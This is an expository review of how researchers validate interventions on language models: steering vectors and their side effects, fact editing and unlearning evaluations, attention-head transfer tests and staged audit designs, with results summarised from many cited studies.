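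For each method, the researchers picked the layer and dose that worked best on validation data, excluding any setting that caused an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions.

Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √( average over untargeted datasets of (score after − score before)² )

Squaring stops gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10. Averaged over methods and models in the same way, the results in percentage points were:

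| Behaviour tested | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours, such as sycophancy | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | (target) | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | (target) |
| Refusal | (target) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

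The worst side effects were much larger than these averages. Social behaviours deteriorated by up to 76%, and suppressing refusals worsened moral judgement by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, from as much as 28% towards the left to 25% towards the right. The table omits the political results because neither direction is harmful in itself, but either shift is a side effect if the aim was only to reduce hallucination.

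Most of the damage was specific to one combination of method, model and goal. Suppressing refusals made Llama's explicit bias and moral judgement much worse but had a negligible effect on both in Qwen. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported claims, PCA also reduced conflicts with the supplied text, while CAA increased them. A side-effect test of one model and method is therefore weak evidence about another. Within the Qwen family, though, social behaviours were the most sensitive to refusal steering at all three sizes tested, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

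Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation, because if features share directions, an intervention meant for one also changes others. They present this as a hypothesis, since their experiments measured the side effects but did not trace what caused them.

### How far to trust the entanglement scores

Of 990 changes in untargeted scores, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84% of the sum of squared changes, so they were mostly larger than the beneficial ones. But chance may explain much of the two smaller figures for social behaviours, 4.2 for steering against hallucination and 3.7 for steering against bias. Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, and the judge model agreed with humans less on these behaviours than on refusal or factual claims. If the judge's verdict flipped at random on 22 of the 110 prompts, the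 score would typically move by about 4 points without any real change in behaviour.

Chance should produce harmful and beneficial changes about equally. For those two figures, the harmful shares of the squared changes were 62% and 67%, fairly close to half. When Siu and colleagues suppressed refusals, the figure was 12.9 and the harmful share was 99%, which is very hard to explain by chance.

The scores can also miss damage. Entanglement prevents gains and losses from cancelling between datasets, but they can still cancel within one. The hypothetical intervention above would contribute only 2.8 points, even though it switched 92 answers between right and wrong. The low figures for reasoning may hide some of this switching.

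They are also weak evidence about longer reasoning. The models answered the main reasoning tests by generating a single token, so the tests could not detect errors that build up over a long calculation. A separate test with long documents also found little change, but the unsteered models scored only 26% to 36% on it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they had little ability to lose. Raj's general benchmarks likewise showed little sign of the steered models' losses on maths problems.

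*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* is more pessimistic about general ability than *SteeringSafety*. It says that steering vectors tend to make models perform worse, often to a highly significant degree, and that many papers either don't measure this loss or use methods that understate it. It recommends testing steered models on small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring how well they predict high-quality text. *SteeringSafety*'s KL filter, which removes the most disruptive settings, may partly explain the disagreement. Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

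Conditional steering did better for those two goals. It adds or removes the direction only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. For refusal, it was about as effective as unfiltered steering and had about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked less well for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the trigger, so steering was often applied when it should not have been. Even for hallucination, conditional steering left Llama more willing to answer harmful requests and much more biased.

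Siu and colleagues also report effectiveness divided by entanglement. This ratio should be reported with both original figures, because a very weak intervention can have a high ratio. For example, LAT's ratio for bias was above 7 in Gemma and Qwen, higher than ACE's 5.96 for refusal in Gemma, but even the successful bias interventions closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score.

### When steering suppresses the wrong outputs

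In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, which had learned only to predict text, but in fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs, so the side effect was larger than the intended effect.

An overall score can hide the difference between an intended effect and a side effect. In a hypothetical example, steering lowers the log probabilities of 50 stereotypical and 50 unrelated sentences by an average of 0.5. The average drop could be 0.9 for the stereotypical sentences and 0.1 for the unrelated ones, or the reverse. Only the separate averages would show whether the intervention worked as intended.

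Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations along fewer directions, so that intervening on one behaviour also changes others. Whatever the cause, a successful test on a pretrained model does not justify the same claim about its fine-tuned version, which is usually the one people use.

### Scores for an edited fact

Researchers usually evaluate a weight edit with three scores. For the Eiffel Tower, these would cover prompts such as:

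- **Rewrite:** "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" should now lead to "Rome".
- **Paraphrase:** "To visit the Eiffel Tower, you should fly to" should also lead to "Rome".
- **Neighbourhood:** "The Louvre is in the city of" should still lead to "Paris".

The rewrite and paraphrase scores measure whether the edit worked. Only the neighbourhood score measures a side effect, and only one kind, changes in the model's answers about related facts. An edited model could score well on all three and still generate text that places the Eiffel Tower by the Seine, or be worse at arithmetic than before the edit.

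Some papers call the three properties reliability, generalisation and locality, and test locality with unrelated questions instead of closely related ones. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, say that locality tests are too narrow to capture all the side effects, and cite 2024 studies in which editing seriously impaired models' performance on other tasks. They also list a fourth property, portability, meaning whether the model can use the edited fact in further reasoning. Portability would cover the river question, but they left it out of their own experiments.

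Changing one fact implies changes to others, which *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls ripple effects. The paper introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits, and found that prominent editing methods of the time often failed to make these further changes. The benchmark covers only a small fraction of possible ripple effects and leaves out those that take more than two steps of reasoning. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

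An edited model can miss a consequence of an edit for reasons unrelated to the editing method. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model may not name the Tiber as the nearby river because it never learned that the Tiber flows through Rome, or because it can't combine the two facts. One way to check is to tell the unedited model in the prompt that the tower has moved to Rome, then ask about the river. If it answers "the Seine", the edited model's failure is weak evidence against the editing method. If it answers "the Tiber", the edit produced a less consistent change than a single sentence in the prompt did.

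Edits can also change facts that nobody would think to test. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that ripple effects come mainly from correlations in the model's internal space, which need not match the connections people see between facts. This could happen with ROME, because its correction spreads to any subject whose key overlaps with the edited subject's. If the key for a Canadian bridge overlapped with the tower's, the edit could change what the model says about the bridge, even if the model answered every question about Paris landmarks correctly.

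### Editing under realistic conditions

The rewrite score is itself less dependable than it looks. Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with two established datasets and a new one, QAEdit, made from ordinary question-answering benchmarks. They evaluated every edit in the way usual in editing research and then in a more realistic way. The average scores across methods and models were:

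| Dataset | Rewrite, usual test | Rewrite, realistic test | Paraphrase, usual test | Paraphrase, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% | 40.5% | 28.3% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% | 77.9% | 35.1% |

The usual test differs from real use in four ways. It gives the model a question without instructions, cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, and gives partial credit for matching words. It also uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts each word of the answer after seeing the correct words before it, even if it would have written something else.

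One of the questions is whom Grete Stern married, and the edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola". Suppose the edited model would really answer "Juan Pérez". Under teacher forcing, it gets the first word wrong, but the test then supplies "Horacio" and the model may well continue with "Coppola". If so, it scores 50% for an answer it would never have given. Or suppose it answers "Horacio Coppola" and then names two other husbands. The usual test stops after the right name, so the model gets full marks.

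Yang and colleagues found that teacher forcing and the cut-off inflated the scores most. The cut-off can hide a side effect of an otherwise successful edit. GRACE and WISE, which add new parameters instead of rewriting old ones, often produced false information after the right answer. GRACE scored 98.3% on QAEdit in Llama 2 under the usual test and 1.2% under the realistic one. ROME's score fell less, from 95.5% to 58.5%. A neighbourhood test with the same cut-off would also miss this kind of damage.

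Yang and colleagues found that single edits had only minor side effects on unrelated questions. The more serious problem was that average success on the realistic test fell to about 10% when they made 1,000 edits in sequence. This figure alone does not show whether the later edits didn't work or damaged the earlier ones. Either way, someone who keeps a model up to date through repeated edits can't rely on tests of single edits.

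Small side effects can accumulate over many edits. Suppose each edit shifts an MLP's output for some unrelated subject by 1% of its length, too little to change any answer. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total after 1,000 edits is typically about 1% × √1,000, or 32%. If they all point the same way, the total is 1,000%. A researcher who plans to make many edits should therefore repeat all the tests, including those for earlier edits, after 10, 100 and 1,000 edits.

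### What a test without failures can show

Yang and colleagues' models are from 2023 and 2024, and later methods may do better. But no finite test set can show that an intervention has no side effects, whatever the method. For every such set, there is a possible intervention that changes other outputs while leaving all the tested ones the same. Conditional steering is close to a real example. If no test prompt sets off the trigger, the steered model will behave exactly like the original on all of them, so the test provides no evidence about what happens when the steering is active.

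It helps to look for side effects without deciding in advance what they will be. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) does this for fine-tuning and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. Its method, MNEME, compares the activations of the original and altered models on general text and looks for features that differ. These features often predicted changes in behaviour nearly as well as the best available comparison. But general text may not reveal changes in specialised subjects, and the paper acknowledges that the method shows correlations, not causes. The method is probably most useful for deciding what to test next, on new inputs.

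A researcher who finds no failures can still put an upper limit on how common they are. Let p be the true probability of a failure. The probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. That would still allow about 10,000 failures in a million uses, and lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

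The right n depends on the claim. Suppose the unmodified model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly. The intervention touches 40 of those 300 answers, and all 300 remain correct. The upper bound on the share of correct answers that the intervention makes wrong is about 1% if n is all 300, but about 7.5% if n is only the 40 it touched.

The real bound can be higher than 3/n if the questions are built from a few templates, because such questions are not independent. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. A Bonferroni correction for ten tested behaviours raises each bound to about 5.3/n.

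A bounded claim for the film-review vector might then read: "On English trivia questions drawn from this collection, adding v after layer 12 at a dose of 1 makes at most 1% of the previously correct answers wrong, with 95% confidence." The claim does not extend to a dose of 2, since general ability tends to fall as the dose rises. It also does not cover prompts that a user finds by searching for ones that make the steered model fail, because those are not drawn at random from the collection.

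## Applying the checks in order to ablation, steering and editing

The four checks require different comparisons for each kind of intervention. Each cell of this table gives a question and the comparison that answers it.

| Check | Ablation | Activation patching | Steering | Weight editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Has the model lost this behaviour, or is its text just garbled? Compare the score with human ratings of ablated outputs. | Does the score separate the two unpatched runs? Compare those runs. | Does the judge respond to opinions or to cheerful words? Compare its labels with human ratings of steered and unsteered texts. | Would the model give the new answer unaided? Compare free generation with the usual cut-off test. |
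| Localisation | Does the behaviour depend on this component more than on others? Ablate equally many random components. | Does the model normally send the variable through this site? Repeat the patch elsewhere, and without any disconnected part. | Is this site better than others? Steer other sites, each with the best vector available there. | Does it matter which weights change? Make the same edit in equally many random weights. |
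| Control | Is the loss due to the named variable? Remove a direction fitted to scrambled labels, with an edit of equal size. | Does the patch carry the variable, or just another prompt's context? Patch from a source with the same value of the variable. | Does the effect depend on the labels, the sign and the dose? Steer with scrambled-label vectors, in both directions, at several doses. | Does the change survive new wording and retraining? Test paraphrases, other formats and partial retraining. |
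| Side effects | What else gets worse? Test other tasks of similar difficulty. | Does the patch carry other variables too? Check whether the answer follows the source where it should not. | Which right answers does it break? Count them among all right answers and among those it touched. | Which other facts and abilities change? Test neighbouring facts, unrelated tasks and earlier edits. |

The order of the checks matters because failing one can make the comparisons below it in the table meaningless. For example, if a judge model counts cheerful words as favourable opinions, a steering vector may score higher than a scrambled-label vector only because it adds more cheerful words.

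### An attention head that passed three tests out of four

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) found an attention head whose removal makes a model worse at clock arithmetic. Putting the head's output back repairs the damage, and a probe can read from that output whether a prompt calls for addition or subtraction. These results suggest that the head passes information to later layers about which operation to carry out, and Quirke tested this directly.

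The study covers Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023 or 2024, with prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. It puts heads through four tests:

1. Necessity. Set the head's output to zero at every token and measure the fall in the log probability of the right answer. The fall has to be larger for one family of prompts than for the others.
2. Decodability. Train a simple probe to read the task or the operation from the head's output.
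3. Repair. Zero the head again, but put its normal output back either at the tokens of the prompt or at those of the answer, and compute the share of the damage that this repairs.
4. Transfer. Copy the head's output from a prompt that needs one operation into a matched prompt that needs another, and see whether the answer follows the source.

In an invented example of a transfer, the target prompt asks for the time 40 minutes before 3:00 and the source prompt asks for the time 40 minutes after it. If the head carries the operation, the patch should move the model's answer from 2:20 towards 3:40. Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if the ranking of the answers changes and the patch does better than matched controls. In one control, the source prompt needs the *same* operation as the target but differs in surface form.

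In Qwen, zeroing the five heads most selective for clock arithmetic lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875, making the answer about 6.5 times less likely on a typical prompt. The largest fall on any other family of prompts was 0.486, a factor of 1.6. The leading head is in the model's first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens, so this head matters mainly while the model processes the question.

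The transfer seems to have brought over much of the source prompt's general context, but no instruction to add. Copying the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, which at first looked like a success. But copying it from another subtraction prompt raised that score by 1.338, and wrong answers in the right format also became more likely.

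The evidence supports the claim that Qwen's clock arithmetic depends on this head while the model reads the prompt, at least under zero ablation, the only kind the screen used. It does not support the stronger claim that the head carries the operation. The probe may also have succeeded by detecting the words "after" and "before" rather than the operation, since a head in the first layer works directly from the vectors for the prompt's words. Quirke's controls for wording found that the strongest directions in some heads reflected the surface of the prompt more than its meaning.

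Eight heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests and were given the fourth, and all eight failed it. In four cases the transferred output barely changed the score of the source's answer, in one it lowered the score, and in three the controls changed the score about as much as the real patch did. A related experiment shows why the rule includes the ranking of answers. Pushing along a small set of directions in another Qwen head raised the source answer's score steadily as the push got stronger, by up to 0.222, but never changed which answer ranked first, even on prompts where the answers were close.

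How much these failures count against the heads depends on whether the transfer test can succeed, and the evidence that it can is mixed. Quirke tried the test on a function vector, a direction computed from examples of a task that is known to make a model perform the task. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% in prompts that left the task open, but had no effect in prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task. The heads were tested under the harder condition, because the rest of the target prompt still called for subtraction. The test did succeed in a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction, where one of three training runs formed a compact internal state that could override the prompt. In that run, pushing along the right direction raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs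 formed no such state, so they provide no evidence about the test's sensitivity.

A head could therefore carry the operation and still fail, for instance because other heads also carry it and outweigh the patch. Quirke accepts this and claims only that portable operation states have not been shown in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt family. This still defeats the original inference, because claiming that a head carries the operation requires positive evidence, which necessity, decodability and repair together did not supply.

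One of the null results is more precise. Quirke added the direction that separates plus from minus in problems of the form (a ± b) × c while Qwen generated its answer. The model gave the other operation's result in 0 of 32 trials each way, which puts the upper limit on the rate of switching at 10.9%, well under the 30% that the study had set in advance as its reference effect. However, steering one of the two ways barely changed the output, so only the trials that steered the other way are very informative.

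### Steering a model's choice of action

An assistant with access to tools, such as a flight search, has to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steer this choice in models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They audit the results with SAKIKO, a procedure with five stages called discovery, detection, intervention, destination and licensing.

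In the discovery stage, the researchers group a model's mistakes on training data by the action it should have taken and the action it took. They call each such pair an error channel (for example, the model should have declined but called a tool) and keep the channels with enough cases. For Qwen 2.5 7B, three channels covered about 78% of the mistakes, and their steering directions had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.71. The directions overlap, but a single "tool error" vector would blend failures that need different corrections.

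This stage can also end the experiment. Li and Li never steered Qwen 3.5 9B because it had 29 correct decisions of one kind, and the rules required at least 30. They later found that the model would have qualified under 57% of other ways of splitting the data. The exclusion followed the rules, but we can learn almost nothing about the model from it.

In the detection stage, a linear probe called the router uses the activation at the last token to estimate whether the input belongs to a channel. If its confidence is below a threshold, the original decision stands. The router therefore determines how many correct decisions steering could overturn. Its accuracy is not much help in choosing which layer to steer, since it stayed level across the middle layers while the effect of steering dropped sharply.

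When the router fires, the model runs a second time with a vector added to one layer's MLP output at every token:

h := h + q·s·d

Here d is the channel's unit direction, s is a typical activation scale for that layer, and q is the dose. The second run is needed because the steering happens in an earlier layer than the one the router reads.

Li and Li fixed the directions, thresholds and doses for three models before opening the test data. They steered one channel, the cases in which the model called a tool when it should have declined, and compared the chosen direction with 59 random directions of the same size. The chosen direction corrected 38 decisions in Qwen3 8B, while each random direction corrected at most 8. It corrected 37 in Qwen3 4B, against at most 2, and 17 in Gemma 2 9B, against 0. No random direction matched the chosen one on the preregistered score in any model, so the p-value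 in each was 1/60, or 0.017, the lowest possible with 59 random directions.

Random directions of equal length are the most lenient of the matched nulls, however, and the sealed comparisons did not include scrambled-label vectors.

Two of the four models that Li and Li studied earlier failed even against the lenient null. In Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. In Mistral 7B, the chosen direction gained 12 decisions, while its opposite gained 19 and random directions gained 29 on average. Random directions probably help because the router fires mainly on wrong decisions, and disturbing a wrong decision sometimes corrects it by luck.

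### Where the steered decisions went

The destination stage follows every decision that the steering touched. For Phi-3.5-mini, the record looks like this:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right action | 107 |
| Wrong | A different wrong action | 46 |
| Wrong | Same wrong action | 47 |
| Right | Still right | 41 |
| Right | Wrong | 52 |

The steering corrected 107 wrong decisions and broke 52 right ones, a net gain of 55. This raised accuracy on the 548 test questions from 48% to 58%, which a paper could have reported as a success. Specificity of cause also looks fine, since a random direction gained 14, the reversed direction 14 and the wrong layer 3. But the steering broke 56% of the 93 right decisions it touched. Even as a share of all 264 right decisions, the 52 it broke come to 20%, far above the 5% that Li and Li would tolerate.

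A stricter router would not have solved the problem of steering overturning correct decisions. The router's confidence was about the same for the correct decisions that steering overturned as for those that stayed correct. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, steering still overturned more than half of the correct decisions it was applied to.

The same change of behaviour can correct a mistake, replace it with another, or spoil a correct decision. Suppose steering makes the model ask for more information when it would otherwise have searched for flights. If the user never named a departure city, the change is a correction. If the user wants something the available tools cannot provide, the model should have declined, so asking for a flight number is also a mistake. If the request was already complete, the model should have searched, and steering has made it wrong. These cases change the number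 of correct decisions by +1, 0 and −1 respectively. The second case cannot occur in a test with only two possible actions, because a model that switches from the wrong action must take the right one.

To measure how well the steering aims, Li and Li use

target-hit rate = A / (A + O)

where A is the number of mistakes that moved to the right action and O the number that moved to another wrong one. For Phi this is 107/153, or 70%.

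### What the licence covers

In the last stage, a configuration earns a "repair" licence only if it passes ten conditions that the researchers froze in advance. These include enough data, a win over the random directions, a limit on broken decisions, and confidence intervals that clear the thresholds. For the three sealed models, the main numbers were:

| Model | Mistakes in the channel | Moved to right action (A) | Moved to another wrong one (O) | Target-hit rate | (A − O) / mistakes, with interval | Verdict |
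|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 0.73 | 0.28 (0.12 to 0.43) | Admitted |
| Qwen3 4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.20) | Declined |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.18) | Declined |

Two models were declined only because they had too little data. Both had positive estimates, but their intervals included the possibility that the steering sends as many mistakes to another wrong action as to the right one. Li and Li calculate that distinguishing a true hit rate of 0.58 from 0.50 would take 245 moved decisions, and Qwen3 4B had only 64.

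Li and Li add that the two models would have been declined even under a looser rule for the hit rate, because their intervals for A − O include zero. This adds only limited support. A − O is above zero exactly when the hit rate is above 0.5, so the two conditions are nearly the same comparison in different units.

The evidence for Qwen3 8B supports only a narrow claim about one channel on one benchmark, When2Call, whose creators generated the labels synthetically. The claim covers which action the model chooses, not whether it then fills in the tool call correctly. The experiment also scored the four actions by teacher forcing, which is known from fact editing to make interventions look more effective than they are. This probably matters less for a choice among four fixed options than for free text.

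The licence also does not show that steering is safe for the decisions it touches. The gate limits damage across all correct decisions, and Qwen3 8B lost none of its 211, but the router had fired on only six of them. With no failures in six trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%. Li and Li note that lowering that upper bound to 5% would require at least 59 touched decisions without a failure.

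It is also unclear whether an internal intervention was needed. Shifting the model's output scores directly, without changing its activations, corrected 37 mistakes, compared with 38 for steering. It moved 21 mistakes to other actions, compared with 14 for steering, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment supports the claim that steering controls the choice, but not the stronger claim that it does so better than a simple adjustment at the output.

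### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge, such as personal data or copyrighted text, from a model's weights. It is harder to check than an edit that supplies a new answer, because a model may stop stating a fact that it still stores. Localised unlearning changes only the weights thought to hold the knowledge, in the hope of removing it more thoroughly and with less damage to the rest of the model.

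In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that localising a fact before editing it can work if researchers localise in the right way. They start from a two-step account of factual recall. MLPs first look up a fact about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and write it into the residual stream. Later components then extract the fact and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and similar methods score components by their effect on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues expected them to favour the extraction step. An edit there would block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the stream, where other components could still extract it.

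They located the lookup step in two ways. For athletes, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. For a more varied set of facts, they used path patching twice, first to find the components that write the answer directly to the output and then the MLPs that feed those components.

The experiments used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping other facts and ordinary text unchanged. The conditions differed only in which weights could change.

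| What they tested | How | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The same training in the lookup MLPs, in traced components, in random components or in the whole model | Lookup edits were the most robust, while traced edits were often no better than training everything |
| Removal | Multiple-choice questions, and probes for the old sport | Lookup edits carried over to multiple choice far better; after traced edits, probes could still read the old sport almost perfectly in early layers |
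| Relearning | Retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, then testing the other half | Up to 63% of the lost knowledge came back after traced edits, about 20% after lookup edits |
| Retained ability | Other facts, similar facts and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | Other methods changed similar facts slightly more often than lookup edits did |

The relearning test retrains the edited model on half of the athletes and checks its answers for the other half. One athlete's sport gives no information about another's, so if the model starts to answer correctly for the other half, the knowledge must have survived the edit in some form. This reasoning fails when the edit covers every basketball player, because a model retrained on half of them could generalize that the rest play basketball too. Guo and colleagues therefore did not count that version. On the varied facts, hardly any knowledge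 came back under any method, so the contrast between 63% and 20% comes from a single task, with test halves of only 8 or 32 athletes.

The probe results are also less independent than the others. Guo and colleagues chose the lookup layers because the sport becomes readable there, so editing those layers should make it less readable. The multiple-choice and relearning results are stronger evidence because the choice of layers did not guarantee them.

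In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that finding and changing specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge, and they report that it does not hold. They also argue that earlier evaluations of the trade-off between removing the target knowledge and preserving the rest were not thorough enough to show that localised methods are effective.

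The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lee and colleagues reject the idea that a change's locality is by itself a sign of effective removal. Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with that, because several of their localised edits did no better than training the whole model, much as Hase and colleagues' work on fact editing would predict. It remains disputed whether any way of choosing the weights gives a real advantage. Guo and colleagues have evidence that one does, from robustness tests that check much more than whether the edited answer appears. But their explanation for the advantage could be wrong, because training the lookup MLPs may produce edits that generalise better even if the model does not store the facts there.

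Nobody knows which parameters hold a fact that a model learned in ordinary training, so neither a better edit nor a better attribution score can establish that a method has found the right ones. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using an attribution method to define the right answer would be circular, since a second method would then score well merely by agreeing with the first. Its testbed avoids this problem by fixing which parameters will store some knowledge before the model sees it. Researchers can then check directly whether an unlearning method finds those parameters. However, knowledge confined to chosen parameters may behave differently from knowledge that spread wherever training put it. Success on LACUNA would show that a localisation method works when knowledge has a definite location, but it would not be evidence that ordinary facts have one.

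### Suppressed or removed

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) tests whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights or only suppresses it. It identifies parameter vectors that encode particular concepts in two open models and checks how unlearning affects them. Existing methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed them during inference. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. These results agree with Guo and colleagues that testing only a model's outputs can miss knowledge that is still there, and that some locations are better targets than others.

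Newer work uses relearning as a standard test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) extends existing unlearning methods with a component called MCU, which targets the minor directions of variation in a model's representations. With MCU, models recovered less of the lost knowledge after a relearning attack on questions about cybersecurity and biology, among others, with little change in their MMLU scores. With a strong earlier method that lacked MCU, models could still recover some of that knowledge.

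Resistance to relearning can mislead if researchers report it alone. Suppose one method leaves a model at 10% on the forgotten questions after retraining, and another leaves it at 25%. The first looks better on this measure, but it also cut the model's accuracy on everything else from 70% to 30%, while the second lowered it only to 68%. A badly damaged model is slow to relearn anything. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point and concludes that robustness has to include retained ability. It also warns against using the overall size of the weight change as a sign of thorough removal, because a large change may have altered weights that the retained abilities need. In the terms of the opening table, a relearning score tests control, and researchers need to report the side-effect check with it.

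### Gates and ladders in other designs

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, arranges the checks as gates, so that a failure stops the researcher from interpreting what follows. A latent world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, using its own internal state, so that a planner can try out actions without carrying them out. The audit has three gates:

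- Capture: a probe can read the relevant variable from the model's state in real situations.
- Resolvability: the probe can also detect how a real action changes that variable.
- Propagation: when the model imagines the same action, the variable changes as it did in reality.

The main experiment used a simulated running cheetah, with its torso speed as the variable. Three models passed the first two gates. Their imagined effects five steps later had an R² between −6.3 and −3.4, which is worse than predicting no effect. The imagined change in the model's overall state pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. But the part that mattered for speed was nearly at right angles to the true effect and about twice as large as it should have been, so a general measure of prediction error could easily have missed the failure.

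The bar for resolvability was fairly low, since the probe explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in the real effects. But the probe's weakness doesn't adequately explain the models' failure, because the same probe did much better on the real outcomes than on the imagined ones. Five models of another design also fell short of the real outcomes, but none failed as severely.

Vakalis uses the early gates to make the final comparison interpretable. In Quirke's study, each test supports its own claim, so when a head fails the transfer test, the claims supported by its earlier tests still stand. A failed test therefore has different consequences in the two designs, and a paper that reports "three out of four checks passed" should state which design it follows.

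A staged design can also start with systems where the true answer is known and move to systems where less is known. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) starts with a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial random process, for which the ideal internal estimate can be calculated exactly. It then uses a synthetic system with planted effects, followed by transformers compiled from known programs. The last two stages are GPT-2 Small, where researchers have documented a circuit that may be incomplete, and Qwen 2.5 7B, where only behaviour is available. If a method fails on Qwen, the earlier stages help show whether the method or the model is responsible.

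The first step exposed a side effect that would be hard to see in a real model. The small transformer tracked two unrelated hidden quantities, and Erramilli tried to control one of them with an estimate and a push that deliberately mixed in some of the other. Error in the target fell from 25.0 to 4.8, not far from the 3.6 that a clean estimate achieved, but the movement of the other quantity roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.079. Erramilli could count this as a side effect only because the second quantity was known exactly, whereas a researcher working on Qwen would first have to think of which other quantities to check.

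Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, an online guide, grades claims in five tiers, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)". To leave the lowest tier, a claim needs an ablation that has a larger effect than a random control of the same size. The middle tier also requires sufficiency, selectivity and a result that holds up when the prompts, ablation method or random seed changes. The weakest kind of evidence sets the tier, so strong causal results cannot make up for an unreliable measurement. The claim about Quirke's clock-arithmetic head would probably stay in the second tier, because there is evidence that the head is necessary but none that it can produce the behaviour with little help from the rest of the model.

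Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field needs shared standards because peer review has sometimes not been enough. In one case, two published studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour, and it took a third to establish that both were partly right and that they could not be compared because their methods differed. The paper's provisional guidelines pair common mistakes with remedies. They recommend that researchers follow probes with interventions, try patching on several kinds of prompt, and test steering on diverse benchmarks. With any of these methods, researchers should also run it on random models or scrambled labels and report the cases that failed.

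These guidelines are much looser than SAKIKO's ten conditions and set no thresholds. Lan and colleagues prefer this for now because the field is still working out what good practice is, and they warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. A precise gate carries the same risk. Qwen3 8B, for example, easily passed one on broken decisions.

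## Whether the checks are sufficient

Suppose the film-review vector v passes all four checks. The judge model agrees with human raters, v steers better at layer 12 than elsewhere, it beats every matched null on new openings, and tests of other abilities find little damage. These results justify the bounded claim that adding v makes the model's film reviews more favourable. Researchers usually want to claim more, for example that v is how the model represents sentiment, or that steering will keep working once the public uses the model. They disagree about whether any set of checks could justify these stronger claims, and whether the claims are needed.

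### The identification argument

The most demanding position comes from causal inference:

1. A claim about a mechanism says *why* an intervention changed the outcome, as well as that it did.
2. Several different mechanisms could usually have produced the same change.
3. The claim is justified only if the evidence, together with assumptions that the researcher states and defends, rules out the other mechanisms.
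4. Measuring the change more precisely does not rule them out.

It follows that an intervention can work perfectly and still leave the claim about the mechanism unjustified.

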